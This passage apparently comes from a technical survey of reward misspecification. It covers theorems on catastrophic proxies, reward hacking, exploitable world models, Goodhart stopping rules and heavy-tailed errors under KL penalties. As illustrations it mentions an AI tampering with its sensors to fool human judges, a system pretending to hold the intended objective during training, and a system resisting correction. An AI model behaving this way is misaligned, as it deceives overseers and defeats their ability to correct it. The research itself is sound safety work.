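If the true objective gives no state a perfect 1 and doesn't score all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when $\beta\ge 1/N$. One such proxy copies the true objective but changes the score of one worst state to 1. That state is the proxy's only maximum, so every optimiser ends there. If $\beta$ is below $1/N$, the test permits no errors, so the proxy is the true objective.

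Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. Unnecessary turns cause delays, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

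The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, but maximising it causes the crash. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four settings equally likely, expected true value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 at $k=10$ and to less than 0.01 at $k=50$.

Adding switches quickly makes the test impossible to meet. Twenty switches give about a million settings, so ruling out a catastrophic proxy would require an error rate below one in a million. A single bad setting is also harder to find among so many, but not by much. If every other setting scores 0.9, the Boltzmann optimiser has a 50% chance of a crash at $k\approx 11$ with four settings and at $k\approx 139$ with a million.

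Perfect states make the result less bleak. Suppose $m$ states have a true value of exactly 1, and the true objective takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when

$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{m+1}{N}.$$

A catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state, because any perfect state it scored correctly would share the top score, and some optimiser would choose it. If the true objective takes more than two values, the proxy must also be wrong about at least one imperfect state. Otherwise, its top-scoring states would be worst states scored correctly, so no proxy score could exceed the lowest true value. Every imperfect state would then have that lowest value, and the true objective would take only two values. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 101 errors, so any error rate below 10.1% rules it out.

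That result sounds reassuring largely because it requires every optimiser to fail. In the same world, a proxy with a single error can give the worst state a score of 1, level with the 100 perfect states. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities will then reach the worst state about 1% of the time, while an optimiser that breaks ties badly will choose it. The line between perfect and imperfect also depends on where the scale ends. If the railway's designers stretched their scale so that two trains going straight scored 1, one error could only tie the crash with the best setting, and the threshold would rise from one error to two.

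### A spike too thin to notice

In a continuous world, no positive limit on a proxy's error rate rules out every catastrophic proxy. A state is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$, where $n$ could be the number of coordinates needed to give the position of every atom in a bounded space. The true objective and the proxy are both continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The test draws states at random from some probability density, and the proxy passes if the chance of an error larger than a tolerance $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true objective, and every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes.

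The construction starts with a copy of the true objective and trims its extremes, raising scores near 0 and lowering scores near 1 by at most $\alpha/2$, which the tolerance allows. It then replaces the scores within a small distance $\delta$ of a state $b$, whose true value is 0, with a cone that rises to 1 at $b$. Because of the trimming, no other state scores 1. A second cone, pointing down to 0 at some other state, ensures that the proxy still covers the full range.

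The error now exceeds $\alpha$ only inside the two cones, and shrinking $\delta$ can make the chance of sampling a state there arbitrarily small. But $b$ is the proxy's only maximum, so every optimiser eventually concentrates its probability around $b$, where the true value is close to 0.

For example, let the world be the interval from 0 to 1, with true value equal to $x$ and every state equally likely in the test. Set $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. An upward spike at $x=0$ and a downward one at $x=0.5$, each with $\delta=0.003$, together cover 0.9% of the interval. The proxy passes the test, but maximising it leads to $x=0$, the worst state.

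Testing the worst state directly would help only a little. If there is only one worst state and the researchers check the proxy there, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic, but some that pass can still lead to states almost as bad.

Another remedy is to assume that neither objective changes too abruptly. At the top of a spike the proxy is wrong by 1. If neither function changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, the error stays above 0.1 everywhere within 0.225 of that point. In one dimension, this region takes up at least 22.5% of the world when all states are equally likely, so a proxy can't be catastrophic if its error exceeds 0.1 in a smaller share of states. In ten dimensions, the region may occupy less than a billionth of the cube. The guarantee from smoothness therefore becomes useless as the number of dimensions grows. In high dimensions, a harmful region can be quite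 broad and still be almost impossible to find by random sampling.

### The right values in the wrong proportions

Spikes make the proxy badly wrong about particular states. Cross and colleagues also study a subtler error, which Neth had suggested was a gap in earlier work on proxies that leave attributes out. Their "trade-off proxy" includes every attribute people care about, measures each one perfectly and always ranks more of it above less. It can differ from the true objective only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

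Maximising such a proxy is guaranteed to lead to the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. But the theorem shows that it could lead to any point on the frontier. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less.

In the proof, Cross and colleagues build a proxy for any chosen frontier state $s^*$. No feasible combination other than $s^*$ itself is at least as good as $s^*$ in every attribute. This leaves a gap between the feasible set and the combinations that are at least as good, and the gap narrows to nothing at $s^*$. They draw a surface through this gap that touches the feasible set only at $s^*$, shaped so that no point on it beats another in every attribute. They then show that some function that rises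 with every attribute gives the whole surface the same score. That function is the proxy, and $s^*$ is its only maximum among feasible states.

They give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen and cares about the number of meals served and the satisfaction of customers. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Suppose satisfaction $s$ and meals $m$ are each measured from 0 to 10, $s^2+m^2$ can be at most 100, and the owners value $2s+m$. The best choice is $s\approx 8.9$ and $m\approx 4.5$, worth 22.4. If the agent swaps the weights and maximises $s+2m$, it chooses $s\approx 4.5$ and $m\approx 8.9$. Despite this large error, the result is worth 17.9 to the owners, which is 80% of the best possible value.

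The worst point on the frontier has 10 for meals and 0 for satisfaction, and is worth only 10 to the owners. Maximizing a trade-off proxy can lead there. One example is $m+s^2/40$, which rises with satisfaction, but only very slightly when satisfaction is near zero. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights would not quite reach that point on this rounded frontier. Weighting meals ten times as heavily as satisfaction still leaves satisfaction at about 1.

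Reversing the weights does more harm on a straight frontier. If $s+m$ can be at most 10, the owners do best by putting everything into satisfaction, which is worth 20 to them. The agent with reversed weights puts everything into meals, which is worth 10 to them.

None of these proxies leads to the worst feasible state, which has no meals and no satisfaction. A trade-off proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the feasible set contains a state that, compared with any other, is better in some attributes and worse in others. A diamond-shaped set has such corners. People may value one corner most and the opposite one least, while the proxy ranks them the other way round. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. If the attributes don't compete at all, one state is best in all of them, and every trade-off proxy leads to it.

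### From existence to likelihood

All these theorems show that at least one bad proxy exists among those that pass a test. Inferring that training will produce one requires knowing how probable the different proxies are, and the model doesn't include those probabilities. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies will be well aligned with people.

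In a crude probability model, a single random error in the proxy is very unlikely to be catastrophic. Suppose the railway with 20 switches has about a million settings, the best is worth 0.9, and exactly one is the worst. The proxy is wrong about one setting, picked at random, and gives it a false score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That score exceeds 0.9 one time in ten, but the setting is the worst one only about one time in a million. The proxy is therefore catastrophic with a probability of about one in ten million.

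If 1% of the scores are wrong in the same way, more than 10,000 settings have wrong scores, and one of them almost certainly has the highest proxy score. An optimiser of unlimited power then chooses an effectively random setting of the switches. This will rarely be the worst setting, but if most random settings cause crashes, it will probably cause one too. Severe loss can therefore be the normal result even when proxies that lead to the worst possible outcome are rare.

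The errors of a trained system don't fall at random like this, and a better model would need to describe where they occur. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which makes a function less probable the longer the shortest program that computes it. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But program length depends on the computer that runs the program. One can design a general-purpose computer on which a particular catastrophic proxy has a one-bit program, and another on which it needs a million bits. As Cross and colleagues point out, one can therefore make the proxy as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the computer, until somebody establishes which computer corresponds to a given training process.

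### Replies to the fragility thesis

Years before these theorems, Grace (2022) objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. A human face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller errors of a different kind. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended objective during training, since its real objective could be almost anything.

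Grace also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point, because people would probably still disagree after long reflection. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. Nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to human values.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that errors which are small in every state do little harm, and cite the uniform-error bound. But they expect the proxy to be close to perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine. A proxy based on human approval will give this state a high score. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the tampering fools the people who supply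 the judgements.

People overrate bad states that look good to them, so the spiked proxy's high score at a bad state should not seem as contrived as it would if errors were accidents. An optimiser will search for such a state if it has the highest score.

Jenner and Treutlein also think that the analogy with faces fails. A face generator produces typical examples of what it has seen. An optimiser would instead look for the image that a face detector scores highest, and with current detectors that image is not a face. Grace's example is good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts, but it doesn't show that the learned concept stays accurate when a system optimises for it. AI systems built to produce typical good plans instead of top-scoring ones would avoid much of the problem, but their plans would stay close to what people have already done. Cross and colleagues likewise favour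 designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which pick from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best one.

The argument from human disagreement is harder to dismiss. If two people care about the same things in different proportions, each person's objective is a proxy for the other's that gets only the trade-offs wrong. By the frontier theorem, optimising either person's values without limit could in principle be very bad for the other. Anyone who isn't alarmed by this presumably believes that people's trade-offs are similar enough, or that nobody will optimise so hard. The same reasons would apply to an AI whose objective has equally small errors. They wouldn't apply to an objective that rewards tampered sensors, because, as Jenner and Treutlein note, presumably everyone would reject it if they knew what was going on.

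A reader's comment under *On the fragility of values* argues that the real problem is the plan to give a machine its values once and for all. People get along despite a poor grasp of each other's values because they can complain and correct one another. The theorems of Cross and colleagues assume one round of training followed by unlimited optimisation, so they don't apply directly to a system whose proxy people keep repairing. Cross and colleagues fear that a very capable system could run out of control without warning, or could work to prevent the correction. People would then get only one attempt, as in the model.

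## Proxies that never reverse a preference between policies

The theorems about catastrophic proxies describe the end point of unlimited optimisation, but real training usually stops earlier, at a point nobody can predict exactly. A proxy would be safer if no change of policy that raised the proxy score ever lowered true value. An optimiser could then stop at any point, or jump to some unforeseen behaviour, without making things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no useful proxy meets this standard.

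### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi,R_1)<J(\pi',R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R_2)>J(\pi',R_2).$$

Otherwise they are an unhackable pair. Ties don't count as reversals, so a pair can be unhackable even if one reward gives two policies the same value and the other ranks one above the other. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

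Such proxies exist for a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also ignore differences in value between rooms if they are small enough. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room never reverses a preference. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen.

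The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 and is truly worth 1. Cleaning both the attic and the kitchen with 90% probability, and nothing otherwise, scores only 0.9 but is truly worth 1.8, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

To see why, let outcomes A, B and C have true values 3, 2 and 0 and proxy values 3, 1 and 0. Both rewards rank A above B and B above C. But an even lottery between A and C is worth 1.5 under both, which is less than B's true value and more than its proxy value. A lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise is worth $3p$, so it truly beats B if $p$ exceeds 2/3 but beats B by the proxy if $p$ exceeds 1/3. Raising the proxy value of B to 1.9 leaves a disagreement only for $p$ between about 0.633 and 0.667, and raising it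 to 2 removes the disagreement. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, for one-step choices such as a language model's answer to a prompt, two rewards rank all randomised policies alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which may differ between prompts.

### Why the rankings must agree completely

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

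The lottery example contains the proof for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Any other policy has the same true value as a lottery that gives the best policy with probability $\alpha$ and the worst otherwise, and the same proxy value as such a lottery with probability $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the lottery halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. For outcome B, $\alpha$ is 2/3 and $\beta$ is 1/3, so the halfway lottery is the even one. Unhackability therefore requires $\alpha$ to equal $\beta$ for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

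Most theory assumes an agent without memory, which has to toss its coins afresh at every step. In a hallway, choosing left or right at random each time is not the same as picking a direction and keeping to it. The proof for these agents uses visit counts instead, in three steps:

1. The value of a policy is a linear function of its visit counts, so each reward function has a single direction in which value rises fastest. Write $u$ for the true reward's direction and $v$ for the proxy's, both scaled to length 1.
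2. If the rewards are not equivalent, $u$ and $v$ differ. A small step in the direction $u-v$ changes true value in proportion to $u\cdot(u-v)=1-u\cdot v$, which is positive. It changes proxy value in proportion to $v\cdot(u-v)=u\cdot v-1$, which is negative.
3. Because the policy set contains an open set, its visit counts leave room for a small step in any direction within the space of achievable counts. The policies at the two ends of the step are therefore both available, and the rewards rank them in opposite orders.

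The theorem depends on linearity. In a later summary with nearly the same title, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse contrasts rewards with two functions of a single number. One rises everywhere, while the other is flat below zero and rises above it. The two never move in opposite directions, so the second is a safe simplification of the first. Reward functions related in this way would let designers leave out detail without risk, but the theorem rules them out.

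The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies, because it holds for any set of policies that contains an open set. Such sets include the policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, and the policies close to a trusted one.

### Finite policy sets and a correction

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random, the step may not end at an available policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

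The three outcomes, without lotteries, show how to find such a proxy. As the proxy value of B rises gradually from 1, the ranking stays correct until the value reaches 3, where A and B tie. Above 3, the proxy ranks B above A. At exactly 3, the proxy's ranking differs from the true reward's but reverses no preference. The general proof moves gradually from the true reward to its negative, which reverses every preference, and stops when a strict preference first becomes a tie. This fails only if all the policies tie at once, since the proxy is then trivial. The original proof included the claim that some path always avoids the trivial rewards.

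*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, May 2026) showed that this step also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. Suppose the only options are A, C and the even lottery between them. The lottery's value is always halfway between the values of A and C, so any reward function ranks the three options correctly, reverses them all or ties them all. The same is true of any two policies, a case the original theorem allowed.

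When the visit counts lie on a line, every comparison between policies depends on the sign of one number. The trivial rewards, for which that number is zero, separate the true reward from its negative, so every path between the two has to cross them. When the visit counts don't lie on a line, a reward is trivial only if at least two numbers are zero at once, and a path can go round the trivial rewards. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues say, the correction is minor, because most policy sets of interest satisfy the extra condition.

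Even the corrected theorem has little practical use. Skalse notes that it works by slightly changing the true reward, so it doesn't help designers who don't have the true reward. It also gives no simple rule for checking an existing proxy. For the cleaning robot, designers would have to compare every possible set of rooms with every other, and 20 rooms give about a million sets.

### Planning with a wrong model of the environment

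An agent can also have exactly the right reward but be wrong about what its actions do. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned program that predicts how the environment will respond. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

The proof about rewards doesn't transfer directly to wrong environment models, because it relies on both reward functions being linear in the same visit counts, and a policy has different visit counts in different environments. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work with the action probabilities. At each policy, they compare the small change that raises value fastest in the model with the one that raises it fastest in reality. If the directions of these changes differ at any policy, some small change raises value in the model and lowers it in reality.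 If they agree everywhere, the two rankings of policies are the same. So on any policy set that contains an open set, every wrong model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. The same argument gives the theorem about rewards as a special case.

The guarantee for finite sets does not carry over. In the counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and chooses between two actions in each. One policy always takes the rewarded action and earns 1 at every step, a second never takes it and earns nothing, and a third takes it in only one of the states. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first policy is worth 10, the second 0, and the third between 0.5 and 9.5, however the environment moves between the states. Every model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model has the unexploitable partner with a different ranking that the finite-set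 theorem would promise.

This refutes the theorem's counterpart for models, but in this example no error in the model can lead a planner to a wrong choice. It remains open whether designers can use any simple condition to identify which finite policy sets are safe from exploitation.

Small reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a tolerance. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, it prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ while reality prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. No such reversal is possible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

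$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this safe horizon is 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps and the same tolerance, $\delta$ has to be about 0.0001.

Errors accumulate this quickly in the worst case because one mistake can affect every later step. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a machine breaks, and nothing afterwards. One of two actions is harmless and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, but the model swaps them. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the harmless action is worth 100 and the risky one about 50, and the model reverses these values. An example of this form shows that the formula can't be improved in general, though in particular cases the formula can greatly overestimate the reversals. For two pairs of models with an effective horizon of 10, it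 guaranteed only that reversals would not exceed about 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest that occurred were 0.66 and 4.35. The pair with the larger $\delta$ had the smaller maximum reversal.

Being $\varepsilon$-unexploitable is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because a reversal counts only if the model's preference and the opposite true preference both exceed $\varepsilon$. The definition therefore allows a model to slightly prefer a truly disastrous policy. The safe horizon rules this out. Its proof first shows that the model misjudges the value of every policy by at most $\varepsilon$, so planning with the model loses at most $2\varepsilon$, by the three-step argument behind the uniform-error bound.

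### Whether the standard is too strict

Unhackability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. An agent that maximises the hackable proxy in the lottery example still picks A, the truly best outcome. An agent that maximises a constant proxy, which is unhackable, may do anything, including the worst thing possible. Even the non-trivial proxy that ties A with B among sure outcomes lets an agent choose B and lose 1.

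Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It rules out policies with a low proxy score and high true value as well as the reverse, although the first kind is usually harmless. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would undervalue solving climate change, but this doesn't matter because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. The exception they make is for simple policies of this kind, which an agent might find early in training. People would see good behaviour and start to trust the proxy, but true value would fall as training continued.

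They chose a strict definition because nobody can reliably predict which policies will arise during training. For example, they cite an agent in a simulated running task that discovered a cartwheel so much faster than any earlier gait that it broke the simulator.

But hackability alone doesn't measure how much true value a reversal loses. If the proxy value of B is 1.9, a reversal between B and a lottery loses at most 0.1 of true value, but if it is 1, the loss can be almost 1. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the correlation-based definition of Laidlaw and colleagues is another looser standard.

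Skalse and colleagues also claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first part of this claim, at least if a learned reward is almost never exactly right. It doesn't support the second part, which conflicts with the uniform-error bound, because under that bound optimizing a hackable proxy can lose very little true reward. The paper's practical advice, to train a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting and then check the policy itself before deploying it, doesn't depend on the second part.

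### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues replace the yes-or-no standard with a measure of how much two rewards disagree. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They discard the part of each reward that can't affect any comparison between policies, then measure the angle $\theta$ between the remaining parts. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically. Any larger angle makes the pair hackable, but the rewards disagree in fewer directions when the angle is smaller.

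The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. Steepest ascent, an idealised form of training, always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, so true value also rises if $\theta$ is below 90°. Eventually steepest ascent reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. From there it can only move along the face, and true value may begin to fall.

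Suppose both rewards are scaled to length 1 and the proxy's direction is 20° away from the perpendicular to the face. The slide is then at 70° to the proxy, so the proxy rises by about 0.34 per unit of distance. If the true reward is 30° from the proxy, it could be at 100° to the slide, in which case true value falls by about 0.17 per unit, or at 40°, in which case true value rises by about 0.77. Someone who knows only the proxy and the 30° angle can't tell these cases apart.

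The stopping rule assumes the worse case and ends training as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's remaining part. In this example the threshold is 0.5, so training stops at the face. Up to that point, true value cannot have fallen for any true reward within the angle. Under steepest ascent the gain per unit never increases, so no later stretch would be safe either. The stopping point also has the highest worst-case true value on the path.

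Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and proxies. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, a share that partly reflects how they generated the rewards. The rule prevented every such decline, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the kind of environment. In randomly generated environments the median loss was about 0.1%, but a few large losses raised the average to about 10%. The rule makes sense mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than achieving high true reward.

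In comments on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, readers objected to the assumption about the angle. One argued that real failures happen because a proxy stops resembling the goal in new situations, as when the British paid for dead snakes and people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so a proxy that looks good on ordinary behaviour can still be at a large angle to the true reward. Another reader expected the rule to stop far too early, because an agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game would have to stop before the first pit in case the true goal was to fall in. A bound on the angle can rule out such a goal, but the rule then depends on knowing that bound.

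A one-step choice among a million outcomes shows how much can depend on when training stops. Half the outcomes have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. The proxy scores all of them correctly except one worthless outcome, which it scores at 1.5. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is only about 0.17°, but unlimited optimisation of the proxy ends at that worthless outcome. If the agent starts by choosing uniformly at random, steepest ascent first moves probability away from the other worthless outcomes, and true value rises from 0.5 to almost 1. After that, the proxy score can rise by only about 0.5 per unit of distance, by moving probability to the overrated outcome. This is below the stopping rule's threshold of about 1.5, so training stops with nearly all the possible value secured.

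If the designers believed the angle was at most 0.05°, the threshold would be about 0.44 and training would continue to the worthless outcome. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may do no better than ordinary training if the bound is too small. They suggest estimating the angle from the method and data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of true value. But in this example, a single wrong score among a million separates a safe bound from one that is too small, and a random sample of expert judgements would probably miss it.

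## Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL penalty

A single overrated outcome among a million can make a stopping rule fail, and nobody can check a million outcomes. A statistical assumption requires less, because it concerns only how often errors of each size occur. Suppose the proxy is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an outcome and $X$ is the proxy's error. An outcome can score highly because $V$ is large or because $X$ is large. How quickly large values of $V$ and $X$ become rare determines which kind of outcome an optimiser mostly finds.

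### What a high score selects for

Suppose the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outcomes with a proxy score of $u$ then have an average true value of $u/2$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the more general result that the average true value is the score multiplied by $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$. Selecting for a higher proxy score therefore always raises the average true value, though by less than it raises the score.

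If $V$ stays the same but the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$ for every $t\ge 1$, outcomes that score above 10 have an average true value of only about 0.2, and those that score above 100 average about 0.02. The highest-scoring outcomes are ordinary ones with huge errors, because an error above 100 occurs once in 10,000 outcomes, while a true value above 100 practically never occurs.

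A distribution is heavy-tailed if $P(X>t)$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that $e^{at}P(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$. Power laws such as $t^{-2}$ are heavy-tailed. Normal, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that both patterns hold well beyond these examples, provided error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold brings average true value back to where it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it is milder than the effect of a catastrophic proxy, because people gain nothing but avoid the worst outcome. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, average true value instead grows without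 bound.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers. To keep the language model where the reward model is accurate, they subtract from the reward model's score a penalty of $\beta$ times the language model's KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous score with almost no KL divergence.

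Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy produces an error above $t$. A new policy raises this probability to $\delta$ and otherwise leaves the proportions between outcomes unchanged. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\delta\log\frac{\delta}{p}+(1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{1-p}.$$

If $\delta=0.0001$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the power-law tail gives $p=10^{-12}$ and a divergence of about 0.002 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). The average proxy score rises by at least $\delta t=100$. The average true value barely changes, because only one answer in 10,000 is different. If true values span a range of 10, their average can move by at most 0.001.

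With an exponential tail, $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$, the same change requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats. No policy can do much better, because raising the average error by 100 requires at least about 95 nats.

In general, a policy gains at least about $c$ by putting probability $c/t$ on errors above $t$, which adds roughly $(c/t)\log(1/p)$ to the KL divergence. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the added divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because a larger $t$ can always offset it. The chi-squared divergence, however, is large, at about 10,000 for the power-law example.

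This argument doesn't need independence, but it proves only that such policies exist. A training run that sampled answers from the reference policy would need about a trillion to get one with an error above a million. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the result depends on how training proceeds.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, can't exploit the tail with so little KL divergence, because it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than $n$. Under the same power law, raising the average error by 100 takes about 3,300 answers and a KL divergence of about 7 nats. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the proxy score of best-of-$n$ for a broad class of heavy tails,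 and conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe failure. But their limit applies to the proxy score, and the chosen answer's score may still come entirely from error.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty can work very well. The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

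If error and true value are independent, the two factors act separately, so true value has the same distribution as if the policy had optimised it directly. Lowering $\beta$ then raises true value as far as it can go. Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed errors, but it also requires $e^{X/\beta}$ to have a finite average for every $\beta$. Exponential error with mean 1 doesn't meet this condition. If true value is standard normal, average true value rises only towards 1 as $\beta$ falls to 1, and for any smaller $\beta$ no best policy exists.

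### When error and true value are related

Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and they show that one natural way to weaken it doesn't work. In their counterexample, true value is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 where true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero everywhere else. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet as the threshold rises, average true value approaches 1 instead of growing forever. (They give the limit as 0, but most of the highest scores come from the top of the range.)

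If the errors in this example instead fall where true value is between −2 and −1, average true value is about 1.6 among outcomes that score above 2, about 0.5 among those above 3, and about −1 among those above 4. Light-tailed errors can therefore make average true value rise and then fall below its starting level as selection gets stricter.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign effect and defines each of the three by what happens among outcomes that score above a threshold as that threshold rises.

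| Effect | Average true value | Correlation between proxy and true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

By these definitions, the catastrophic Goodhart described by Kwa and colleagues is weak. The example in which true value falls to about −1 is also weak, because the value could have fallen further, so a "weak" effect can still do harm.

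Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop independence in two cases. If true value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, average true value above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between proxy and true value, so any proxy that starts out positively correlated with true value is benign here, no matter how the error depends on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive numerator. The correlation still fades among outcomes selected for very high scores, because their scores differ little.

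In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power-law error is large only where true value is close to its minimum of zero. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, outcomes that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. With the lighter tail $t^{-3}$, the average is about 0.000001, so they conclude that lighter tails make the damage worse. But fewer outcomes pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. Selecting the top one in a million leaves an average true value of about 0.000001 under either tail. Under milder selection, the lighter tail does less damage. Among the top 1%, average true value is above 3 with the lighter tail and about 0.13 with the heavier one. Average true value falls to zero under extreme selection because the error depends on true value. With independent errors, it would only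 return to its starting level of 1.

### Overoptimisation curves

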